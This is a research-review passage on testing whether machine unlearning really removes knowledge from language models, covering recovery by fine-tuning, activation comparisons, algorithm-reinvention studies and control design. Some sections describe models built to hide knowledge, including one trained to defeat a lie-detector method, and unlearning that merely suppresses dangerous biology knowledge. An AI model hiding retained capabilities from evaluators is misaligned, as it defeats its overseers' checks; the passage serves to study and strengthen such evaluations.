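| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

The result for RMU is hard to explain without hidden knowledge. Mathematics problems teach no virology, yet after training on them the model's biology score returned almost to its original level, while its general exam score fell slightly. With gradient difference, the biology score rose by 27.7 points and the general score by 29.8. That unlearned model had scored near chance on both exams, so its low biology score reflected general damage rather than a failure specific to biology. It probably still retained the biology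 knowledge, because training on mathematics wouldn't have taught it the answers.

Shortcuts also limit this argument. A repaired model could go back to favouring long options, and that rule alone scores 46%. The final scores for NPO and gradient difference are only slightly higher, but RMU's 69.5% is well beyond what the rule could explain.

The same researcher also tried removing a single direction from the activations, the average difference between the original and unlearned models on forget-set prompts. This raised the biology score from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU, from 34.3% to 57.9% for RMU with ILU, and from 26.6% to 56.4% for NPO. General scores stayed flat, and removing random or matched control directions brought no significant recovery. But although the NPO model's score more than doubled, it still produced incoherent text whatever the question when it had to write its answers out.

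The researcher read the two RMU models' responses to questions where the chosen answer had changed. Only 40% of these responses from the RMU model, and 47% from the version with ILU, contained reasoning that supported the right answer. The others contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or gave no support for it. This suggests that the exam score overstates recovery, but the fair comparison is with questions that the same models had answered correctly both before and after, where only 63% and 60% of responses had sound reasoning. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning rather than the recovery. The samples were small, so the remaining gap of 13 to 23 points is approximate.

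Asking different questions can sometimes reveal hidden knowledge without retraining the model. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. When asked directly, the model unlearned with RMU revealed 4% of the facts. The researchers then added indirect questions, such as how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, and counted a fact as revealed if any question brought it out. The share rose to 80%. More questions give more chances for a lucky guess, but few people would guess 73 seconds. Models unlearned with two other methods stayed at 0% on the same questions, so the questions evidently don't give the answers away.

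### Comparing a model's internals with a reference

All of these tests depend on getting a model to answer. Another approach is to compare its activations with those of models that never saw the forget set. *Erased, but Not Gone* does this for image classifiers that have to forget one class. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which pictures two models treat as similar:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

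K is a table of how similar each pair of pictures is according to one model's activations, and L is the same table for the other model. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the entries. A CKA of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern.

Two models retrained from scratch aren't identical, because training involves chance. The researchers therefore trained ten and measured how much they differed from one another. On pictures of the forgotten class, the CKA between pairs of retrained models mostly lay between 0.777 and 0.836. An eleventh retrained model, which they had kept aside as a check, averaged 0.800 against the ten. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

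| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained models, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Retrained, kept aside | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.90% | 0.630 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 |
| UNSIR | 0.00% | 27.55% | 0.017 |

SCRUB, SSD, POUR-D and Amnesiac are almost indistinguishable from retraining by accuracy alone, but their activations clearly differ from those of the retrained models. The researchers take a centered kernel alignment (CKA) value outside the normal range to show that a model differs from a retrained one, but they don't take a value inside the range as proof that it has forgotten.

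A model can also differ from the reference for reasons other than leftover knowledge. UNSIR has the lowest CKA in the table because it badly damaged the model, as its low accuracy on the other classes shows. Amnesiac is also very far from the retrained models, yet it never regained the forgotten class when the researchers showed it five pictures. CKA with a reference therefore reflects both the remaining knowledge and the side effects of removal.

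Comparing the unlearned model with the original would also help, since leftover knowledge should keep the two similar and damage should make them differ. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim et al., 2025) found both patterns in larger image classifiers. Some unlearning methods badly damaged the model's internal representations. Others mainly changed the last layer, so the model stopped naming the forgotten classes but its activations stayed very similar to the original's.

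### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can also test a measure of forgetting on models whose training history they know. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small language models on TOFU's forget set, in various formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. They then calculated how often a measure gives a higher score to a model with the knowledge than to one without it, where a rate of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

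They also fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set itself and did the same to a reference model. This training supplies the answers, so every model should improve. The grade is

relearning grade = rise in the reference model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score

with a maximum of 1. A low grade means that models which had seemed to forget improved much faster than a model that had never known the facts.

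| Measure | Tells presence from absence | Relearning grade |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Membership test | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Overlap with the right wording | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

A membership test uses how well the model predicts a text to estimate whether that text was in the training data. Extraction strength depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. Once Dorna and colleagues included the results for rounding, extraction strength ranked best overall among the 12 measures they compared. Overlap with the correct wording, which many unlearning studies rely on, often failed to separate the two groups.

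The first column doesn't show whether a measure can detect hidden knowledge, because the 30 models that had the knowledge had never undergone unlearning, so nothing had suppressed their answers. A measure could separate the groups perfectly and still classify a model as lacking knowledge that was only suppressed.

The relearning grade has a different flaw, because it compares how far the scores rise and ignores where they start. Suppose fine-tuning raises the reference model's score from 0.4 to 0.6 and an unlearned model's from 0.1 to 0.6. The grade is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which suggests hidden knowledge. But the unlearned model ended up no better than the reference, which never knew the facts. It may have risen further only because unlearning had pushed its score below the reference's starting score, as gradient ascent tends to do. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the scores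 after fine-tuning, when an unlearned model with hidden knowledge should score higher than the reference.

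## Can unlearning test whether a model could have made a known discovery itself?

Safety researchers count it as a failure when removed knowledge returns after unlearning, but a researcher interested in scientific discovery might count it as a success. If a model has really lost a famous algorithm and then produces it again without being taught, it must have worked the algorithm out. This test could help settle whether language models can discover things or only recall what they have read.

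### Yang's proposal

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, set out the idea as a procedure:

1. Choose a result that a computer can check, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. Collect its "forget-closure", meaning every statement, proof or program that expresses the result, all paraphrases, the intermediate results that entail it, and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it.
3. Unlearn the whole closure. Then look for remains with reworded questions, probes on the activations and small amounts of fine-tuning.
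4. Give the model only the permitted axioms and tools, and ask it for the result. A proof assistant or a hidden set of test cases decides whether it succeeded.

The paper contains no experiments. Yang expects success to show that the model can generate knowledge, and failure to show that it depends on stored fragments. The inference from failure is much weaker than the one from success, because a model can also fail when the unlearning has damaged it. Yang would check for damage with unrelated benchmarks, such as part of MMLU. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and a model could keep its score while losing some of its ability to reason through a long problem.

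The closure also has no clear endpoint. The axioms of mathematics entail every theorem, so a researcher has to stop somewhere before removing them. If the researcher stops too early, the model keeps intermediate results that contain most of the discovery, but going further may remove things that the human discoverers knew. Yang runs into this problem when he suggests unlearning the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a word in a text without rereading characters, along with everything that leads up to it. The model would then derive a fast search method, for instance by reasoning about prefix functions. But a prefix function, which records how much of a partial match the search can reuse, is the main idea in KMP, so the test can't both remove it as part of the closure and let the model use it.

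### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). In the latest version of the paper, from October 2026, they use 20 classic algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They make a model unlearn one algorithm, describe the problem the algorithm solves, and ask for a program that meets a strict limit on running time. The model can submit several programs and gets feedback on why each one failed.

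One of the targets is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It repeatedly takes the unvisited point with the smallest known distance and uses it to update its neighbours' distances. The test has three levels of help: no hint, the general idea, and a list of the steps.

For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model ever succeeded without a hint. Those they did recover tended to be simple in structure or in their main idea. Zhao and colleagues accept that unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, which would make the test too easy, so they treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what the model could invent. They conclude that current language models have limited ability to make foundational innovations in algorithms.

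### When is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Leftover knowledge is only one of the things that can move the recovery rate:

recovery rate ≈ rate for a model that never knew the algorithm + help from leftover knowledge − general damage − trained avoidance

The recovery rate is an upper bound on the model's ability only if leftover knowledge raises it at least as much as damage and learned avoidance of the subject together lower it. Suppose a model that had never met an algorithm would invent it in 20% of attempts. If leftover knowledge adds 10 percentage points, damage subtracts 8, and avoidance subtracts 15, the recovery rate is 7%. Treating that as an upper bound would understate the model's ability by almost two-thirds.

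Zhao and colleagues tested their unlearned models on AIME25, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems that have nothing to do with remembering a particular algorithm, and the results show clear damage. Gemma-4-12B scored 82.2% before unlearning. Afterwards it scored 68.0% on average across the algorithms, and only 45.6% after unlearning one of them. A model with losses this large is a poor stand-in for one that never read about an algorithm but is otherwise unchanged.

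Inventing an algorithm may also be more sensitive to such damage than answering a single exam question. If the invention took five insights, and damage cut the chance of each to 83% of its original value, the chance of having all five would fall to 39% of its original value (0.83⁵). Nobody knows whether the steps fail independently, but the example shows why a moderate loss on a benchmark can't simply be subtracted from the recovery rate.

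The damage varies a lot between models. In the paper's first version, from April 2026, which used ten algorithms and a partly different set of models, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell only from 81.3% to 77.0% on AIME25, and from 55.2% to 50.3% on a benchmark of programming problems. General damage is therefore less likely to explain its failures than Gemma's.

Its recovery rates still depended heavily on the conditions of the test. In the April version, the model received no feedback, feedback from a verifier of its own kind, or feedback from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The instructions told the verifier to explain why a program had failed without mentioning the solution. The researchers also trained the unlearned model further by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another's outputs, because earlier work had found that this makes unlearning harder to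 reverse. These are the percentages of successful attempts without hints:

| Unlearned algorithm | No feedback | Self-verifier | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Self-verifier, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray code | 22.7 | 70.3 | 87.5 | 39.1 |
| Bellman–Ford | 2.3 | 15.6 | 72.7 | 10.2 |
| Dijkstra | 11.7 | 22.7 | 49.2 | 20.3 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 21.1 | 44.5 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| Euclidean | 36.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 81.2 |
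| Prim | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Four others | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Better feedback raised the average from 9.5% to 34.8%, so 9.5% was not the limit of what the model could do. Without feedback, the model's answers became shorter from round to round, and sometimes abandoned the problem or attributed the failure to the test. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 can probably describe all of these algorithms, and its explanations may have contained cues despite the instructions.

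Distillation raised some success rates and lowered others, by up to 31 points. Zhao and colleagues call the results consistent because the same five algorithms remained solvable. That is a fair description of which algorithms the model could recover, but shifts this large mean the rates themselves are rough. A measured rate of zero also doesn't rule out occasional success. With 128 attempts per algorithm and hint level, as in the April version, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

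### Training a model not to derive the answer

The unlearning procedure may also have taught the models to avoid the solution. It began with fine-tuning on refusal-style answers. According to the April version, the researchers made these by replacing the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, collecting the original model's answer that it didn't recognise the string, and then putting the real name back. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Another model judged the answers and rewarded only those that were readable, invented no algorithm names and revealed nothing about the target.

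The last condition causes the difficulty. In one example from the April version, the model was asked about shortest-path methods that use a heap (a structure for quickly finding the smallest item). It described the right procedure but failed to name Dijkstra, and it got no reward. Zhao and colleagues present this as proof that their training removes the concept and not just a keyword. But a model that had forgotten the algorithm and worked it out again would have written much the same thing. In the latest version, the judge is even instructed to penalise a "fresh derivation". The training therefore discourages the behaviour the test is supposed to look for.

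The check that unlearning worked can't distinguish avoidance from ignorance either. Its multiple-choice questions include "I am not sure" as an option, and another part of the check asks which algorithm suits a given problem. A model trained to say it doesn't know would pass regardless of what it still knew.

Zhao and colleagues have two replies. First, they kept application tasks, which ask for a working solution to a concrete problem, out of the unlearning data, which should make avoidance less likely to carry over to the test. But the unlearning data did include questions such as "How to solve the shortest path problem?", and the test requires the same solution written as code. Models often apply what they learn in training to requests that differ more than these two do.

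Their second reply is that detailed hints restored much of the performance. This is good evidence against the most extreme explanations, since a model that writes the algorithm when given the steps can still program and doesn't always refuse to produce it. However, the most detailed hint makes invention unnecessary, and its instruction to follow the listed steps could override a habit of avoiding them. The check could therefore miss damage to the model's ability to search for ideas, or a habit of dropping one particular idea.

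When a model fails even with a hint that spells out the whole method, the failure lies in something other than invention. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers by cutting them into blocks and using seven block multiplications where the obvious method needs eight. In the April version, the detailed hint gave all seven products, the formulas for combining them and an outline of the program, yet all three unlearned models failed. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded only after further reinforcement learning on the test problem itself. The obstacle may have been the practical demands of writing fast code. The extra training gave higher rewards to correct programs that ran faster, and the latest version's hint adds advice on the order of the loops.

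Two failed attempts in the latest version look more like avoidance. In both, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm but proposed its central step, using a priority queue to process points in order of their current distance. It then dropped the idea because it belonged to Prim's algorithm, which uses a similar loop to connect all the points of a network with the least total length, and went back to a slower method. In the April version, the judge had penalised any answer saying that Prim's algorithm or a priority queue could find shortest paths. The model may have been confused, since the two algorithms are alike, and two selected examples can't show how often this happened. Still, the model found the key idea and rejected it in both attempts, and a recovery rate counts them the same as attempts in which it never came near the idea.

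### Unlearning one algorithm and testing another

The decisive control for general damage is a sham intervention, in which a model unlearns one algorithm and is tested on a different one. Suppose a model that had unlearned Strassen's algorithm were tested on the KMP task. If it did nearly as well as the original model, general damage would explain little of the failure after unlearning KMP. If it did almost as badly as the model that had unlearned KMP, general damage would explain most of that failure.

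The paper doesn't report this control in its main text or appendices. It would need no further training, because the researchers already have a separate unlearned model for each algorithm and could run each one on the other tasks. The closest evidence comes incidentally from the failed attempts described above, where the model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm wrote a sound version of Bellman–Ford, an older and slower way to find shortest paths. Its general ability to write algorithms had evidently survived in that case.

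The control can miss damage to the model's ability to invent. A model that still remembers KMP can simply recall it, and recall may survive damage that would prevent a long search for a new idea. Adding new problems that the original model could solve only by reasoning would help detect such damage.

The control also can't detect avoidance of the unlearned algorithm, because avoidance is specific to the target. To detect it, the researchers could run the whole unlearning procedure on an algorithm that was absent from the model's training data but that the original model can work out when asked. There would be no knowledge to remove, so any fall in success would come from damage or avoidance. Comparing that fall with the results on other new problems would distinguish damage from avoidance.

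### Banning the name

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test without changing the models' weights. They blocked the tokens that make up the algorithm's name, so the original models couldn't write it, and gave them the same problems. Recovery rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely too much on memorised knowledge.

A name can help a model recall a solution. Once the model has written "Dijkstra", the steps and code that usually follow that word become more likely. If the ban prevents this and the model can't find the solution by reasoning, its score falls for the reason Zhao and colleagues give.

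But the ban affects more than memory. It also blocked single letters, presumably to stop a model from spelling the name out. Letters are common variable names in programs and mathematics, and the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks fell under the ban too. Blocking a word forces the model to write something it otherwise wouldn't. If it can't write "Dijkstra", it may write "Prim" and then follow the wrong method, much as an inserted sentence can mislead a model about its own reasoning.

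The obvious sham control is to ban the name of an unrelated algorithm made up of similar tokens. If that lowered the recovery rate by 15 points, reliance on the right name would account for only about 8 of the 23. Even that 8-point effect would reflect how the model solves the problem when it can remember the answer. It wouldn't show that the model couldn't invent the answer without the memory, just as a student who looks up a formula may or may not be able to derive it.

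The experiment is more useful as evidence against the upper bound. Banning a name doesn't remove knowledge or change the model's weights, yet recovery rates fell by 23 points. A large fall after unlearning could therefore also come partly from disrupting how the model finds and expresses a solution.

### Models whose reading stops before the discovery

A cleaner design is to train a model only on texts from before the discovery. Nothing then has to be removed, so the test avoids both the damage that removal can do and the risk of training the model to avoid the topic. Developers who filter dangerous biology out of training data also keep knowledge out from the start. A cut-off date also excludes later textbooks, paraphrases and applications, much of which Yang would have to collect by hand. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911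 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing such models on later inventions, including Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and xerography, patented in 1942. They haven't reported results on these, but they did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to write Python from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 tries per problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one success, the model was given a function that shifts every letter forward by five places and wrote its inverse by changing a plus to a minus.

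Later knowledge can leak into such a model through misdated documents, or through new introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but the model can still reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text-recognition systems can also insert later facts when they transcribe old pages. The chat version was trained partly on one Claude model's judgements and on conversations with another, and this training could also pass on modern ideas. Leakage biases the test in the opposite direction from damage, because it makes a remembered result look like a discovery.

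Checking for leakage is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and counts correct answers about events after the cut-off as leaks. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since a model may have read about an event and be unable to recall it. Another common check measures how well a model predicts descriptions of events from each year, on the assumption that its predictions should get worse after the cut-off. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of Classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840, predictions also got worse in models with no cut-off at that date. One of these had trained on a collection that contained the test text. Worsening predictions are therefore poor evidence that a model's training data are free of leaks.

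Historical models are also weak for reasons unrelated to their ignorance of later discoveries. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. The historical model did worse on average. On knowledge questions, removing those that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Poor scans are probably one cause. With the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

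If the 1930 model failed to invent the Turing machine, it might be too weak a reasoner. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would be a large improvement, but results from such a model would still be weak evidence of what the strongest current models could discover.

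### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an unsolved problem requires neither unlearning nor a historical cut-off, because there is no known answer for it to remember. Such tests stopped being hypothetical in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the models weren't succeeding mainly by searching for a case that disproves a conjecture.

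Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes new AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published in October 2026. They multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication, so this is the sort of counterintuitive step that models struggled to make in the April version of the unlearning study. The result contradicts the broader conclusion that current language models have limited ability to make foundational innovations in algorithms, although it came from much larger systems and doesn't show that a model with 4 billion weights could invent KMP.

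Unsolved problems, however, make poor controlled experiments. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a problem is or whether a solution is within reach, so a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Successes are also more likely than failures to be published. People may contribute important ideas, as in Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, where the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents. The literature may also already contain most of the steps, even though the full answer is new. Unlearning, by contrast, lets a researcher choose the target, repeat the attempt 128 times and vary the hints.

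Recently solved problems could offer many of the same advantages. A researcher could take a model whose training ended before a solution appeared, cut off its internet access, and give it the problem many times with different levels of help. The researcher would know that the problem is solvable, a computer could check many of the answers, and the model would be modern and undamaged. Any later fine-tuning would also have to exclude the solution, and researchers would have to keep finding new problems, because each published solution can enter the next model's training data.

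## How would a removal test with all the needed controls be run?

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn dangerous biology and wants to know whether the knowledge is gone. The exam has 1,273 four-option questions, the same number as the biology section of WMDP. All the scores in this example are invented.

The developer needs four models and already has two, the base model and the unlearned model. To make the third, the sham model, the developer applies the same unlearning procedure to the base model but targets an unrelated topic, such as medieval history. The fourth, the reference model, is trained in the same way as the base model but without the dangerous biology texts.

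The developer gives all four models the exam, then fine-tunes the base, unlearned and reference models on the same school mathematics problems and gives those three the exam again. These problems contain no biology, which follows Feng and colleagues' principle that a recovery test should add as little information as possible.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 73% | 72% |
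| Unlearned | 31% | 60% |
| Sham | 66% | – |
| Reference | 33% | 35% |

The results come from simple subtraction:

- raw drop = 73 − 31 = 42 points
- part due to side effects = 73 − 66 = 7 points
- rest of the drop = 42 − 7 = 35 points
- gain beyond the reference model's = (60 − 31) − (35 − 33) = 29 − 2 = 27 points
- share of the gap recovered = (60 − 35) / (72 − 35) = 68%

Unlearning mostly hid the knowledge. Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored about as low as a reference model that had never read the material, so unlearning appeared to have worked. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems then restored about two-thirds of the base model's advantage over the reference. Even more of the knowledge may have survived, since a different recovery test might restore more.

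### What each subtraction assumes

Subtracting the sham's 7 points assumes that damage lowers a model's score by the same number of points whether or not the model has biology knowledge. That is doubtful when scores are this close to chance. Guessing gives 25%, so the base model was 48 points above chance and the sham model 41, or 85% of that. If damage always leaves 85% of a model's margin above chance, a model that scored 33%, like the reference, would fall only to about 32%. Losing access to the knowledge would then explain about 40 of the 42 points, not 35. Side effects explain little of the drop under either assumption.

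The 27-point gain includes 2 points that the unlearned model gained only because it started below the reference. The recovered share uses only the final scores, so it avoids this problem.

The comparison also assumes that the reference differs from the base model only in the missing texts. A generally weaker reference would score too low and inflate the recovered share, so the developer should check that the two models do equally well on unrelated exams.

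The reference model should go through the base model's training stages in the same order, because the order can change the effect of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same models on the same four datasets in different orders. They then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets, which had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 7.9 if that dataset had come first and by only 0.2 if it had come last. They also prove that, for linear regression, gradient ascent makes two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially. Their results concern methods that use only the forget set, but matching the order takes little extra work.

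### Matching the sham

A sham is informative only if it does about as much incidental harm as the real unlearning, and using the same settings for both doesn't guarantee this. *PreUnlearn* (2026) applied fixed settings to different sets of Wikipedia text and found that the damage, measured by perplexity, varied substantially between forget sets. The damage decreased with distance from the forgotten text but did not disappear.

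The sham topic should therefore resemble the real one in how hard it is to unlearn. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, identified two causes of difficulty in image classifiers. One is entanglement, which is high when the forget set and the retain set overlap in the model's activations. The other is memorisation:

memorisation of an example = P(right answer if it was in the training data) − P(right answer if it was left out)

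Estimating this for a language model would take a lot of retraining. A rough substitute is to pick a sham topic on which the base model also scores about 73%. The model should also have learned both topics at the same stage of training, given what Yu and colleagues found.

The developer then has to decide when to stop the sham. There are three natural stopping points: the same number of training steps, the same size of weight change (the distance between the weights before and after), or the same damage to skills the model should keep. They can conflict, as these invented numbers show:

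| Procedure | Steps | Weight change | Loss on a general exam | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real unlearning | 200 | 1.0 | 3 points | 31% |
| Sham, equal steps | 200 | 0.7 | 1 point | 69% |
| Sham, equal weight change | 290 | 1.0 | 2 points | 66% |
| Sham, equal damage | 400 | 1.4 | 3 points | 63% |

The estimate of side effects is 4, 7 or 10 points, depending on the match. Matching the number of steps reproduces the procedure most literally, but the sham will do too little harm if its topic is easy to unlearn. Matching the weight change ignores where in the network the changes fall. Matching the damage seems the most relevant, but it can overcorrect. MMLU includes questions on virology, so a model that really had lost its virology would lose points there, and the developer would keep damaging the sham to match a loss that isn't a side effect. The developer should first remove those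 questions from the general exam, then choose the main match before seeing the biology scores, and report all three. The choice hardly matters in this example, because even 10 points is a small part of 42.

The choice of text on which the developer measures damage also matters. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured damage on the forget set, on harmless text from the same field and on general Wikipedia text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the forget set and by about 100 on the harmless text, but left it unchanged on the general text. If a developer had matched a sham to this model only on general text, the sham would have seemed to need no damage.

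Heavy damage makes every one of these matches harder, so it helps to set a limit on damage beforehand. In their main comparison, Deeb and Roger chose unlearning strengths that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5% of its original value. Dorna and colleagues were more lenient and discarded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness.

### Luck in the questions and in the training

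A score on a limited number of questions has a standard error of

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For 1,273 questions it is at most 1.4 points. The difference of 25 points between the unlearned and reference models after fine-tuning then has a 95% margin of about 4 points, and the recovered share of 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 77%. The reference's gain of 2 points could easily be luck. (These figures treat the models' errors as independent. All the models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually narrow the margins.) Smaller tests are much less precise. With 157 questions in each of two runs, Deeb and Roger put their margin at up to 5.5 points.

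Training involves luck as well, and more questions can't reduce it. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the luck in training the original model from the luck in unlearning it. If a researcher trains I models and unlearns each of them J times, the average result has

variance = (1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

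Here σ_train and σ_unlearn are the standard deviations due to training and to unlearning. If they are 3 and 2 points, unlearning a single model ten times leaves a standard deviation of 3.1 points, because repeating the unlearning doesn't reduce the 3 points from training. Unlearning ten separately trained models once each leaves 1.1 points.

Removal tests commonly start from a single trained model. Lanyon and colleagues instead trained 75 image classifiers for each of their scenarios to measure how results vary between models. SSD, an unlearning method with no randomness, gives the same result every time it is run on the same model, so it looks perfectly reliable when tested on only one. When SSD was used to remove a whole class of images, accuracy on that class had an average variance of 455 between trained models, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 points. Results for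 some other methods hardly varied, so a test can't assume a standard amount of variation.

Training usually costs more than unlearning, which can make it worthwhile to unlearn each model several times. The best number is

J = √((σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

rounded up. With standard deviations of 3 and 2, and training 50 times as expensive as unlearning, J is 5. Nobody will repeat the pretraining of a large language model for this, but the stages after pretraining can be cheap. Lanyon and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on TOFU in about ten minutes.

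### Showing that two models are the same

Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored 31% and the reference 33%. A standard significance test finds no difference between them, but that doesn't show that they are equal, because with few enough questions the test would find no difference for any unlearned model. With only 100 questions, for example, the same scores would be compatible with the unlearned model being anywhere from 13 points worse to 9 points better.

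Equivalence testing assumes that the models differ and requires evidence that they match. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With 1,273 questions, the interval for the invented scores runs from −5.04 to +1.04 points. With a margin of 5 points, the test therefore narrowly fails to show that the models are equivalent, even though they don't differ significantly.

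In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, made them unlearn half, and built reference models by repeating the training without that half. Of the 820 unlearned models, 322 passed a screen for leftover knowledge, but only 28% of those 322 were equivalent to the reference models, which had never learned the removed facts.

Yang and Yeung set their margin by retraining the reference model several times and measuring how much the results differed. For the typical model family, the difference was at most 0.93 nats in nine out of ten cases (a nat is a unit of log probability, and 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5). It would make no sense to require a closer match than retraining achieves, but this method sets a looser margin for model families whose retraining results vary more. In the family with the most variation, the margin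 was 2.92 nats, and that family supplied 29 of the 38 unlearned models that passed the screen, which combined an equivalence check against the reference with checks for damage. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest family's margin, 0.82 nats, to all of them, only 4 passed.

### Models that hide knowledge on purpose

A failure to recover knowledge is weak evidence that it was removed unless the test can find knowledge that is there. A positive control checks this with a model known to have the knowledge but hide it, such as Deeb and Roger's model with hidden birthdays. In the invented example, recovery succeeded, so the test evidently works. If the unlearned model had ended at 36% instead of 60%, the developer would need a positive control to check whether the same mathematics problems could recover deliberately hidden knowledge.

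Yang and Yeung report detection rates for several such controls. They used nine small models from five families, with five training runs each, for 45 cases in total. An unlearned model fails their screen if it does significantly better on the forgotten facts than on similar invented facts that no model has seen.

| Model tested | What it knows | Result of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Everything | Failed 45 of 45 |
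| Reference | Never learned the facts | Passed 44 of 45 |
| Router | Everything, but a question naming a forgotten subject goes to a model that never learned the facts | Failed 35 of 45 |
| Suppressed answers | Everything, but with 10 subtracted from the logits of the forgotten answers | Failed 17 of 45 |

So the screen caught the router 78% of the time. A pass was 4.4 times as common for the reference as for the router (44 against 10). If both were equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise the probability of real absence from 50% to only about 81%. This is useful evidence, but too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

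The screen did badly on suppressed answers because it flags only answers that are too probable, and this model makes them very improbable. Adding the equivalence check and checks for damage reduced the number of cases that passed from 28 to 12. In those 12, the penalty happened to bring the answers close to the reference's probability. Yang and Yeung expect that brief retraining on the forgotten facts would expose such a model, because it would relearn them immediately.

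Positive controls exist for tests of activations too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* tried its recognition score on two models that other researchers had built to hide knowledge. The score identified the hidden answer 93% of the time in a model that answered properly only when given a password, and 90% of the time in a model that had undergone circuit breaking.

A method that detects knowledge hidden in some ways can miss knowledge hidden in others. When the researchers trained a model to defeat their method, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, although the model could still answer when prompted with a trigger. A developer should therefore include a positive control that hides knowledge in the way the unlearning method is most likely to. For RMU, the control should scramble activations rather than hide the knowledge behind a password.

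### When a reference model costs too much

For knowledge from pretraining, a true reference model requires pretraining again. Running the whole test on invented facts takes less compute. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) generate synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. They fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and a second copy, the reference, only on those the model should keep. This can show whether a method removes facts that a model learned by fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove.

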